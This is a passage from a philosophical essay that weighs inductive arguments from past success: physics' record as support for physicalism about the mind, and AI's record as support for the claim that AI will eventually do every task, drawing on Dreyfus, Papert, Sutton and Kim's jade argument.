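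Melnyk also cites evidence about minds themselves. Brain-imaging studies find distinctive neural activity when people do mental arithmetic, picture a scene, rehearse a movement or attend to a part of the body that nothing is touching. This is what one would expect if neurons realize mental states. A dualist can explain it too, but only by adding many laws of nature that tie each kind of experience to its own kind of brain activity. The dualist also can't explain why those laws hold or why a non-physical mind needs a brain. Melnyk concludes that physicalism is the better explanation because it is simpler. This is a better reason for choosing between the two views than science's record of success, but it is an argument from simplicity and depends little on the number of past successes. Tomasetta (2015), in *Physicalist Naturalism in the Philosophy of Mind*, finds both the argument from the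 success of science and the argument from the completeness of physics weak.

### Can physics show that physics is complete?

Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett have argued that the conservation of energy nearly proves that physics is complete. They reason that a soul has no mass, speed or charge, and therefore no energy, so it would have to create energy from nothing to push a neuron.

Tiehen's *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* answers with a case about a bomber. An enemy plane is about to shoot the bomber down, but an escort destroys the enemy plane first, and the bomber hits its target. The escort was one cause of the explosion at the target, though it passed no energy to the target. Tiehen then imagines a ghostly substance that is about to stop a billiard ball, and a second one, "prevectoplasm", that always stops the first from interfering. The ball rolls into the pocket exactly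 as physics predicts. Nothing has violated a conservation law, but the ball would have stopped without the prevectoplasm, so something non-physical helped cause the ball to reach the pocket.

Nobody believes in prevectoplasm. It is meant to show that physics could be incomplete even if all the physical facts and laws were just as they are. Some physicalists can reply that preventing a preventer isn't real causation, but this would commit them to a disputed theory of causation. In *Conservation Laws and Interactionist Dualism*, White (2017) reaches the related conclusion that conservation laws do not support the completeness of physics strongly enough to make denying it unscientific.

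Physicalists can instead support completeness by induction, as Melnyk does elsewhere. Scientists have found sufficient physical causes for a great many physical effects, so probably all physical effects have them. Tiehen raises two problems for this argument but allows that both may be solvable.

The first is that fundamental physics may contain no causes to count. Its basic laws work equally well in both directions of time, whereas causes normally come before their effects. The laws also relate whole regions of space and time, and don't pick out one event in a region as the cause. At that level, Lee Harvey Oswald's shot is no more a cause of Kennedy's death than the publication of a philosophy paper in 1951. Many philosophers conclude that causation exists only at higher levels, such as chemistry or everyday life. If so, fundamental physics provides no examples for the induction, although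 thermodynamics and other less basic parts of physics still might.

The second problem is that a physicalist has to hold that causal relations are physical too, and Papineau's argument can't show this. He argues that if thirst were non-physical, it would have no effects, but it makes no sense to say that if causation were non-physical, it would not be causal. The physicalist needs a different argument, and Tiehen thinks the obvious candidate is that physicalism is the simpler view. But if simplicity is a good enough reason to think causation is physical, it should also be a good enough reason to think consciousness is physical, which would make the induction about causes unnecessary.

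A physicalist could answer the first problem by dropping the word "cause" and claiming only that earlier physical states, together with physical laws, fix the chances of later ones. Physics has many examples of this, but the claim would also be true in the world with prevectoplasm. The record of physics is strong evidence against minds that make matter behave differently from what physics predicts, but it can't be evidence against anything that leaves every physical event unchanged. The only reason to reject such a thing is that a theory without it is simpler, and most people probably find that reason sufficient.

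### What "physical" means in a claim about future physics

The conclusion that the mind is physical has a further difficulty, called Hempel's dilemma. If "physical" means whatever current physics describes, physicalism is probably false, because current physics is probably incomplete or mistaken. If it means whatever a finished physics will describe, nobody yet knows what physicalists are claiming. A finished physics might even include minds among its basic ingredients, and physicalism would then count as true even though physicalists mean to deny that minds are basic.

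Gyenis (2025), in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, notes that Carl Hempel was writing about a narrower claim, that the language of physics could serve for all of science. Later philosophers turned his point against claims about what exists, and Melnyk named it Hempel's dilemma in 1997.

Melnyk, in *From Materialism to Physicalism*, accepts the first option and its consequence. On this view, endorsing a scientific hypothesis only means thinking it more probable than any rival of similar ambition, so someone can endorse a hypothesis whose probability is well below one half. Melnyk adds that current physics may not be so improbable, since it has more and better evidence than past physics had. This position is consistent, but it needs much less support from the record of successes. Someone who says that science will explain the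 mind usually means that it probably will, not just that every other specific proposal is even less likely.

Papineau takes the second option. He starts from some plain physical effects, such as stones falling and the matter in our arms moving, and defines physics as the science of whatever is needed to explain them fully. Physics is then complete by definition, so his substantial claim about the world is that physics will not need any mental categories. He readily believes that physicists will have to add to energy, fields and spacetime, but not that they will have to add minds. If they did, he remarks, they could look for unexplained physical events inside people's heads instead of paying for particle accelerators.

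The history of physics gives this claim fair support. Physicists have revised their basic categories several times since Newton, and no established theory has included a mental one. The nearest thing to an exception is the idea that consciousness plays a part in quantum measurement, which Eugene Wigner explored in the early 1960s. As Gyenis points out, Wigner offered it as speculation, and some versions of quantum mechanics make the same predictions without any reference to minds.

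The dilemma also separates the claim that science will explain the mind from the claim that physicalism is true, which people tend to conflate. If a future science included consciousness as a basic ingredient, with laws connecting it to the brain, science would have explained the mind, at least in part, but physicalism as Papineau understands it would be false. Physicalism could also be true while the explanation remained too hard for anyone to find. The successes on Melnyk's list bear more on what the mind is than on whether people will ever understand it.

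### Counting theories that failed

The claim that current physics is probably mistaken also comes from an induction. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed a dozen once-successful theories that scientists now reject. They included the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humoral theory of medicine, phlogiston, the caloric fluid that was supposed to be heat, and the ether that was supposed to carry light. Laudan thought that for every successful past theory whose central terms we still take to refer to real things, we could find half a dozen whose terms do not. The argument that present theories will probably turn out false because most successful past ones did became known as the pessimistic induction.

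Laudan's list also includes the vital force. Physicalists can count the same episode as a success without contradicting Laudan, because they are counting phenomena that ended up with a physical explanation and he is counting theories that were rejected. Planetary motion has a similar history, since Einstein's account of gravity replaced Newton's and both were physical explanations. The pessimistic induction therefore gives reason to expect that the first successful physical account of the mind will turn out wrong in important ways, but no direct reason to expect a non-physical account.

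P. Kyle Stanford's version, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), is more troubling for arguments about consciousness. He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence and that later scientists accepted. Darwin, for example, supposed that parts of a parent's body send off tiny particles that form the corresponding parts of the offspring. He never considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. Melnyk's case from brain imaging depends on choosing the better of two explanations, physicalism and dualism. If Stanford is right, the true explanation could easily be one that nobody has proposed.

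In *The pessimistic induction*, Mizrahi (2013) judges the pessimistic induction fallacious both as a deduction and as a generalization from past cases. The generalization is weak because Laudan's examples were not chosen at random. A fair test would list the successful theories of the past, pick some at random, and only then check how they fared. Even the list would be hard to draw up, because there is no agreed way to say where one theory ends and the next begins. Mizrahi also rejects using Laudan's examples simply as counterexamples to the idea that success is a sign of truth, and a reliable sign can have some exceptions.

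Roush (2010), in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, asks why our predecessors' mistakes should lower our confidence in our own theories. Pessimists have to show that the old unreliability is relevant to us, and it might not be if scientists now use better methods. Critics make the same kind of objection to Melnyk's inference from past successes when they ask whether minds are enough like kidneys. Applied to an inference from past failures, the objection is that modern chemists may not be enough like the believers in phlogiston.

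Ludwig Fahrbach argued in 2011 that current scientific theories differ from discarded ones at least in how much evidence they have. The amount of scientific work, measured by numbers of scientists or papers, has long doubled every fifteen to twenty years. At one doubling every twenty years, seven-eighths of all the work ever done falls in the last sixty years. Laudan's examples of discarded theories come from the remaining eighth, and Fahrbach argued that the best theories have been stable through the recent period, when scientists did most of their testing. Sampling evenly by amount of work makes the record look much better than sampling evenly by century.

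This is a good reason not to treat phlogiston and modern chemistry as equally risky. But a physicist in 1890 could have used the same arithmetic to show that most work in physics was recent and that Newton's mechanics had survived it. Within forty years, relativity and quantum mechanics had replaced Newton's mechanics at the fundamental level. Fahrbach's better point is that today's theories have passed a great many tests. This justifies more confidence in the periodic table or the cell than in theories of consciousness, which have passed very few.

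### What survives when theories change

Gyenis argues that an optimistic induction and the pessimistic one can both be right because they concern different properties of theories. The pessimistic induction is about whether the things a theory posits survive its replacement, while Gyenis's optimistic induction is about whether the theory's ability to distinguish between situations survives. Gyenis thinks that in physics this ability nearly always has survived.

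To make this exact, Gyenis considers regions of space and time, such as a laboratory over the course of an afternoon. A theory groups together the regions to which it gives the same observable content, and this grouping is the theory's "empirical structure". A later theory refines this structure if it separates every pair of regions that the earlier theory separated, and perhaps more. It can do this without keeping anything the earlier theory posited. For example, there is no caloric fluid, but modern physicists can still tell apart any two samples that caloric theorists could correctly tell apart by their heat.

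One possible counterexample is N-rays, a supposed new kind of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot announced in 1903 and believed he could detect. A visiting physicist soon showed that he couldn't, so later physics lost no real distinction by dropping N-rays. Historians also debate cases in which a new theory gave up some of the old one's achievements, but Gyenis knows of none in which physicists lost the ability to tell observable situations apart. Physicists also have a strong motive to keep any theory that draws a distinction nothing else can, which is a reason beyond the number of past cases to expect the pattern to continue.

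Gyenis applies this to the mind. If current physics can tell apart any two situations that current psychology can, and future physics will tell apart any two that current physics can, then future physics will tell apart any two that current psychology can. Even if future physics abandons particles and fields, physicists would never need today's psychology to tell two situations apart.

The induction supports only the second of those premises. The first is about present-day physics and psychology, and no history of replaced theories can establish it, though Gyenis argues that it is plausible. Many dualists could also accept it. If laws of nature tie every experience to a particular kind of brain activity, then when two people's experiences differ, their brains will differ too, and a sufficiently detailed physical description will include that difference, whether or not the experiences themselves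 are physical.

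## The argument that AI will do every task because it has done so many

In the 1950s, when AI had done very little, people began inferring that it would do everything. On 14 November 1957, the social scientist Herbert Simon gave operations researchers in Pittsburgh a banquet speech he had written with the computer scientist Allen Newell. In the speech, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. They also predicted that in a "visible future" the problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

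Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long passages of the speech, which show how little evidence Simon and Newell had. One program could tell the letter O from the letter A, and another found proofs in logic. A manufacturer had a computer that designed small electric motors. Other programs played decent checkers, played rudimentary chess or composed music in the style of Palestrina. Simon warned the audience that successful examples were "still very few".

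So most of the support had to come from a theory. Simon and Newell thought they had discovered that people use rules of thumb, or heuristics, to solve problems that have no fixed procedure, and that any large computer could do the same. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes a history of the field which says the young researchers believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would have understood the core of human thought. If that had been true, a handful of successes would have been enough to expect the rest, just as a physicist who knows why copper conducts needs only a few pieces to conclude that all copper does.

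All four forecasts missed their deadline. Chess took forty years instead of ten. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, and AI has since proved much more important theorems. The forecast about music is hard to judge, and the one about psychology never came true. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997), Newell spent much of his later career on the limitations that kept those first programs from becoming a general theory of the mind.

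Simon's most quoted forecast is that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, though people often date it to 1965, and points out that the next sentences make it less extreme. Simon expected people to keep the jobs where their advantage over machines was greatest, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. He thought machines would be able to do all human work, but that the economy would use them for only part of it. Even so, no machine in 1980 came anywhere near being able to do all the work a person can do.

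The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, were confident for similar reasons. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) suggests that they had solved many hard problems with simple models, and that the remaining problems seemed similar. Computers were already doing calculations that only highly skilled people could do, while any child can understand a sentence, so people had little reason to suspect that understanding a sentence would be harder for a machine. In hindsight, the hardware alone might have made the organizers hesitate, since the IBM 701, which one of them had designed, had only about 9 kilobytes of memory.

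### The Bitter Lesson

Later optimists had many more successes to point to. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error to earn rewards), drew a general conclusion from them in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use ever more computing power had beaten methods that relied on human knowledge of the subject.

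Sutton's main examples come from four fields. In chess, researchers tried to build in what good players know, but Deep Blue won mostly by searching through positions. In Go, the winning programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned from examples did better than rules programmers had written for finding edges and shapes. In each field, building in human knowledge helped at first but later held researchers back.

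The bitter lesson is a generalization from past comparisons of methods, and it says only that general methods end up beating hand-built ones. That could be true of every task, including tasks that no method does well. Even if the lesson had no exceptions, researchers could use it to choose what to try but not to conclude that it will work. To conclude that AI will do every task, one must also assume that a general method with enough computing power eventually succeeds at anything. Sutton's four fields can't show that, because he picked fields where something had already succeeded. The economist Brad DeLong, who reposted the essay, accepts that the approach keeps winning but asks "within what problem-space bounding frontier?" (DeLong 2025, *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*).

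The essay's argument did get a new test. Large language models, which learn by predicting enormous amounts of text, have improved greatly since 2019 as companies trained them with more computing power. They might not have improved, so this is stronger evidence for the argument than another example from the past would be.

In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton himself calls language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. They benefited hugely from computing power, but they depend on a finite supply of human writing. He has been calling them a "dead end" since at least 2025, when he appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*. His main complaint is that a model's internal settings stop changing once training ends, so it can't keep learning from experience as people and animals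 do.

Sutton is still an optimist about AI. In a May 2026 lecture at MIT, which the student newspaper The Tech covered in *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he said that the core of a generally intelligent agent might fit in five pages of code, and he sketched a design. He also admitted that the design needs a reliable way to keep learning without forgetting, which nobody has yet, so he had no large-scale examples to show. The person who compiled the best-known record of AI's successes therefore expects some future system to be generally intelligent, but doubts that the method behind most of the recent successes will produce it.

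In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) doubts that the lesson carries over from games to language. A Go program can play against itself millions of times, and the rules determine who won each game. A language model can learn what a summary looks like from text that another model generated, but the facts in the summary have to come from people. If Rogers is right, mathematics is more like Go than like most writing, because a computer can check a formal proof without human help.

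### Limits that fell

Another argument for optimism is about the sceptics. People have often said that some task was beyond AI, and AI has then done it, so we should doubt the next person who says so. The list of examples is long, and these are some of the clearer ones:

- **1965:** The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play "even amateur chess" and that the limit of what digital computers could do might be near. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, reports with some glee that he arranged for Dreyfus to play a new MIT program, and that Dreyfus lost badly.
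- **1966:** A committee advising the US government said that machine translation of general scientific text was not "in immediate prospect". By the late 2010s anyone could get a usable translation free of charge.
- **1967:** By Papert's account, Dreyfus argued that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its robot arm had won 13 of 29 table tennis matches against people.
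- **2014:** Armstrong and colleagues gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs new ideas, and whose solution nobody could therefore put a date on. A mathematician and an AI model proved it in 2026.
- **2021:** The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed "conversational companions" among the technologies that had turned out much harder than people expected. OpenAI released ChatGPT the next year.

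The Riemann hypothesis is the most impressive of these. It puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from estimates such as the logarithmic integral, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow than the one OpenAI had published in September.

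Alpöge did much of the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes his account that he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the search. The proof shows that AI can contribute to mathematics at the highest level. It is less clearly an example of what Grace and colleagues asked researchers about, which was machines working unaided.

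Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, says the proof "changes everything", both for mathematics and for the world. That may turn out to be true, but a proof in number theory is not much evidence that AI can do jobs like nursing or plumbing.

One problem with treating the list as evidence that AI has no limits is that hardly anyone on it said "never". The committee was talking about the near future and was right about it. Armstrong and colleagues said only that nobody could predict the date, and Mitchell was describing the technology of 2021. Dreyfus complained that his remark about amateur chess only described existing programs, though Papert wondered why he had made it if it implied nothing about later ones. Only Dreyfus's broader claim about digital computers asserted a permanent limit.

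The other problem is that sceptics can be unreliable without the opposite view being true. If people who call tasks impossible are no better than chance at picking out the impossible ones, their opinion is no evidence either way, and we should go back to whatever we thought of the task before they spoke. The argument from fallen limits is a good reply to someone whose only reason for doubt is that a task seems too human for a machine, but not to someone who has a specific reason to think the task differs from the ones AI has done.

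### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus thought he had such a reason. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had accused AI researchers in the 1960s of a "first step fallacy", and Dreyfus popularized the phrase. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes the definition Dreyfus gave in 2012. The fallacy is to assume that the first programs and true AI lie on one continuous path, so that any improvement to a program, however trivial, is progress towards the goal.

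Calling something a first step assumes that the path leads to the goal. Dreyfus objected that early success is no reason to assume this, just as climbing a hill is no reason to think that one will eventually reach the sky. His brother Stuart, an engineer, said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Each branch would take the monkey higher, so its record of success would be unbroken until it reached the top of the tree.

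In the 1960s there was a concrete reason why AI's successes might not continue. Many programs worked by searching through possible sequences of steps, and the number of sequences grows very quickly as problems get bigger. Papert gives 7 as a plausible average number of legal moves in checkers and 30 in chess. Looking six moves ahead means considering about 118,000 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess, and each further move multiplies the chess figure by another 30. Most everyday problems have far more options than chess and no list of legal moves. A search program's success on a small puzzle was therefore weak evidence that it would succeed on large ones.

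Dreyfus thought the deeper obstacle was common sense, the vast background knowledge that people use without noticing. For example, someone betting on a horse race may need to know that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. People see at once that this matters, but Dreyfus doubted that a programmer could write down in advance everything that might matter.

Mitchell made the same case against the AI of 2021. Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 had each been called a step towards something general, and none of them had common sense. Mitchell added that a system can succeed at a task without having the ability the task is supposed to test. It may have learned a shortcut, such as a pattern of words that tends to go with the right answer. In that case, an optimist who took the result to show that machines can now read would be mistaken.

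### Replies to Dreyfus and Mitchell

Papert, a mathematician at MIT, answered Dreyfus in 1968. His memo is very rude, but the main argument is good. He said that Dreyfus would see one algorithm fail and conclude that the problem was unsolvable. For example, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every item. He also treated the difficulties that Simon and Newell had honestly reported in particular programs as obstacles for every possible program.

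Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored the capacity of computers. A task beyond the machines of the 1960s might still be possible for a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity. He also denied that the field was stagnating. The pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes, while the engineers who later worked on supersonic airliners spent their time on specialized problems. Papert thought that kind of maturity can look like a standstill to an outsider.

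Papert agreed with Dreyfus on a more important point, that past successes alone don't show AI will succeed at other tasks. He wrote that AI would deserve all of Dreyfus's ridicule if hopes for it rested on neglecting "demonstrable differences" between the areas where it had succeeded and the ones it was trying to enter. They disagreed about whether Dreyfus had found any such differences, and Papert was clearly right that Dreyfus had found none in the cases of chess and checkers.

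Mitchell's critics similarly argued that it seemed odd to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards generality, since it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, which earlier programs could not do. Mitchell had stressed that games like chess and Go turned out easier for machines than everyday skills like walking down a crowded street. One critic replied that mathematics and physics might turn out to be easy too. Someone objected that mathematics is open-ended, whereas chess and Go are finite games. The results of 2026 support the critic's suggestion, at least for proving theorems.

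### What became of the methods that Dreyfus attacked

In the short run, Dreyfus was right and Papert was wrong. By the early 1970s researchers were finding that programs that worked on simplified problems failed on realistic ones. A 1973 report to the British government was scathing about AI research, and funding fell in Britain and the United States. In the 1980s companies built "expert systems" out of rules that human specialists supplied, and these saved some firms millions of dollars a year. But they tended to fail in unfamiliar situations, because the specialists relied on common sense that nobody had written into the rules.

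Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's 1965 report expecting to side with the AI researchers, but concluded that its criticisms of the methods of the time were largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". Armstrong and colleagues also admire the report, but say Dreyfus went wrong by taking his conclusions to extremes. He had said that long-run progress would need non-digital machines, but the systems that now write essays and prove theorems run on digital computers.

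On Muehlhauser's charitable reading, Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with explicit symbols and rules. Read that way, his claims were mostly right but much narrower. By 1992, in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus described his book as a view of "a bygone period of history".

AI succeeded at chess with roughly the old method on much faster machines, as Papert had suggested it might when he asked about size, but vision and language needed a different approach. In a 1961 panel discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, the mathematician Claude Shannon guessed that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which no single component has a simple job and large groups of components work together. His description fits neural networks fairly well, except that today's networks run as programs on ordinary digital chips.

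Neural networks also once looked like a dead end. In 1969 Papert and Marvin Minsky proved that the simplest kind had severe limits, and funding for research on every kind nearly disappeared. A second attempt in the 1980s worked on small problems but didn't scale up. From about 2010, much more data and computing power, along with better training methods, turned the same basic idea into the most successful approach the field has had. Anyone who had concluded from the earlier failures that neural networks would never achieve much would have made the mistake that Papert accused Dreyfus of making.

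This history gives little support to confident claims about a single method. The heuristic programs of the 1950s and the expert systems of the 1980s both had successes, then stalled far short of their inventors' hopes. It is therefore reasonable to take seriously Sutton's claim that language models will stall too. But neural networks stalled twice and recovered, so a stall, if it comes, may not be final. Language models also no longer rely on one fixed method, since companies now also train them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which is closer to what Sutton recommends.

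This history gives more support to the claim that some future method will do each task. When one approach stalled, researchers eventually found another that went further, and a good part of what Dreyfus thought out of reach has now been done. But this has happened only perhaps three or four times, depending on what counts as a new approach, and the gaps between approaches were long. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish progress that needs only "grind", which managers can schedule fairly well, from progress that needs new insight, which nobody can schedule well. Past changes of method needed insight, so the record gives some reason to expect more of them but very little reason to expect them by any particular date. AI systems that can supply ideas as well as labour might shorten the wait.

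### How people choose the examples

Both sides in this dispute argue from lists of examples they have selected. *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell* is a page on AGIRecord, a website that collects failed predictions of AI success. It correctly marks the pair's chess forecast as wrong, but the site doesn't show how many sceptics were also wrong. An optimist's list of supposed limits that AI has overcome likewise leaves out the predictions of success that failed.

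In the same year as the panel discussion, Shannon also said he confidently expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. Mitchell quotes this among the overconfident forecasts, while Muehlhauser quotes Shannon's more cautious remarks to show that some early researchers had doubts.

Some famous failed predictions may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found enough errors in the article to take the denial seriously, including Alan Turing's name given as "Ronald". But Minsky did make a failed prediction in 1967, when he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

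A commenter on Armstrong's *AI prediction case study 2* noticed a further problem with an optimist's list of limits that AI has overcome. If someone says that AI will never do a task, one success proves them wrong, and the task goes on the list. If someone says that AI will do a task eventually, its failure so far doesn't prove them wrong, because the task counts only as "not yet" done. So apart from mathematical impossibilities, there is no matching list of limits that AI failed to overcome.

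It is better to collect every prediction one can find and check how accurate they were. For the 2014 study by Armstrong and colleagues, two researchers searched online for predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. They found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else, leaving out dates after 2100. More than a third put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years after the prediction was made, and this pattern was as common among predictions that had already failed as among the rest. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the dates were little better than random guesses.

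This history is useful, but it isn't a random sample either. Muehlhauser looked at 65 forecasts from the same collection and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Most researchers never published a date. The 67 British and American computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were much more cautious than the famous quotations suggest. Among them, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years and 42% thought it was more than 50 years away.

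In the discussion under Armstrong, in *[LINK] The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, someone also objected to the 2014 paper's case studies, suggesting that it included Dreyfus only because he had turned out to be partly right, since critics who were simply wrong are easier to forget. Someone replied that the Dartmouth proposal was very wrong and is also famous. That shows that people remember some failures, but not that they remember failures and successes equally well.

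A predictor's success rate also depends on who grades the predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published a book of predictions in 1999, many of them for 2009, and by one count of his own he got 102 out of 108 right, or 94%. Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers, whose verdicts were "true" or "weakly true" only 42% of the time. That is still quite good for such specific predictions.

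The fairest test would use a list written before the outcome was known. Mitchell's 2021 paper opens with a short list of technologies that had disappointed people: self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions. Five years later, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots. Driverless taxis carry passengers in a number of cities, but there are far fewer of them than the 10 million self-driving cars in one forecast for 2020. Robots that can do most of the housework in an ordinary home seem the furthest behind.

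## Why success in one kind of case may say nothing about another

Companies have found it far easier to build a good chatbot than a robot that does housework. Perhaps tasks fall into kinds, and success at one kind is little evidence about another. Cognitive tasks would then be a heterogeneous class, one whose members differ in whatever produces the property in question. Philosophers have studied how such classes affect induction, mostly in a dispute about whether psychology can have laws, and their standard example is jade.

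### Kim's jade argument

The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but have different chemical structures. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, asks whether observed samples can support the claim that all jade is green. (Some jade is white, but that doesn't affect the argument.)

Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade, and every piece was green. Then someone rechecks the records and finds that all of them were jadeite. The samples are strong evidence that jadeite is green, but they are no evidence about nephrite, the other mineral called jade. So "all jade is green" is not well supported, even though every sample is a positive instance of it.

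Kim concludes that "Jade is green" is really two laws joined together, one about jadeite and one about nephrite. If both are true, the sentence resembles a law in one respect, in that any pebble would be green if it were jade. But it isn't projectible across the two minerals, because finding that one is green gives no reason to expect the other to be.

The samples do raise the probability of the joint claim, which can be misleading. Suppose someone gives each of the two laws an independent 50% chance, so that "all jade is green" starts at 25%. Once the jadeite samples have made the first law practically certain, the joint claim rises to about 50%. More jadeite samples can't raise it above 50%, and the chance that nephrite is green has been 50% throughout. Melnyk's induction from kidneys and rocks to minds has the same problem.

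Kim also argues that if instances always supported claims about a mixed class, claims would be far too easy to confirm. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, illustrates this with 50,000 imagined cases in which ibuprofen relieved arthritis, with no exceptions. Everyone with arthritis also has "arthritis or lupus", so the same cases are positive instances of the claim that ibuprofen helps everyone who has arthritis or lupus. If those cases strongly confirmed that claim, they would also strongly confirm anything it implies, including that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, even though none of the cases are about lupus. By the same reasoning, a computer's victories at chess would show that computers can look after toddlers, because each victory is a success at "chess or childcare".

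Kim sees nothing wrong with a class just because someone can describe it using "or". "All emeralds are green" can also be split into two claims, one about African emeralds and one about non-African emeralds. A jeweller who has seen only African emeralds still has reason to expect the rest to be green, because they are the same mineral and we can expect similar things to behave in similar ways. Jadeite and nephrite, however, differ in structure, which determines many of a mineral's other properties.

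### Fodor's and Block's replies

Kim was mainly interested in pain. Many philosophers think that different physical states can realize pain, one in humans, another in reptiles and perhaps a third in Martians. If they are right, Kim argues, pain is like jade. Suppose psychologists have established that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. The pains have this effect because of how human brains are wired. Martian brains would be wired differently, so the human evidence would give no reason to expect the same of Martians. There could be separate sciences of human and reptile pain, but no single science of pain.

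Fodor (1997), in *Special sciences*, replied that sciences such as psychology and economics plainly find regularities that hold across very different physical mechanisms. One of his examples over the years was Gresham's law. When two kinds of money have the same face value, people hoard the kind that is worth more in itself, and it drops out of circulation. Money can be metal, paper or an electronic record, which have almost nothing physical in common. Loewer (2009), in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, quotes Fodor admitting that he had no idea why such different mechanisms should produce stable regularities.

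Loewer finds it very implausible that the laws of economics are something over and above the laws of physics, but he allows that a biologist can have good evidence for Mendel's laws without knowing how physics produces them. This seems right, and it suggests why Gresham's law is a poor counterexample to the jade argument. People have seen good money disappear whether it was gold or silver, and whether the bad money was debased coin or paper. Economists therefore have evidence from physically different kinds of money, like a jeweller who has examined both of the minerals called jade.

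Fodor also objected that jade is the wrong comparison for pain. Only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, so that list is closed, while the list of states that could realize pain is open, since silicon creatures, if they existed, might feel pain. Block thinks this supports Kim's argument, because an open list seems an even worse basis for induction than a closed one. The list of cognitive tasks is also open, since people keep inventing new ones.

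A better reply to Kim is that things can differ physically and still be alike in the way that matters. McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, points out that astronomers classify orbiting bodies by mass, position and movement, and ignore their chemistry. An iron asteroid and an icy one are the same kind of thing for predicting orbits, but not for predicting what will melt. McClamrock accepts Kim's point about jade but considers it an unusual case.

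Block answers that projectibility is a matter of degree and depends on the property. He starts from what he calls the Disney Principle. Teacups think and talk in Disney films, but a real teacup doesn't have enough structure to do either. The laws of nature limit the ways of building a thing that thinks, so things that think probably have other properties in common too. Evolution, learning and deliberate design add further similarities because they tend to solve similar problems in similar ways.

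Some findings about one species should carry over to others. An animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus will also respond to similar ones, but less so as the similarity decreases. The psychologist Roger Shepard found that this response falls off along the same kind of curve in very different cases, including pigeons seeing colours and people hearing Morse code. He also showed that a good engineer would build in such a curve, so Block would expect it even in an artificial intelligence. Other findings depend on accidents of how our bodies are put together, and we should not expect them to carry over to creatures with different bodies, such as Martians. For example, American airmen in unpressurized planes in the Second World War felt pain from old dental work done without local anaesthetic.

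Even jade, which is two different minerals, supports some inductions. Valero (2023), in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, argues that nearly every class is projectible to some degree, meaning that what we observe in some members gives us some reason to expect it in others. He quotes the philosopher P. D. Magnus, who observes that both kinds of jade are hard, inedible and good for making tools. Block adds that finding green jadeite gives us at least a slight reason to expect green nephrite, because people probably wouldn't have given the two minerals one name if they didn't look alike.

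### Are "phenomenon" and "cognitive task" like jade or like emerald?

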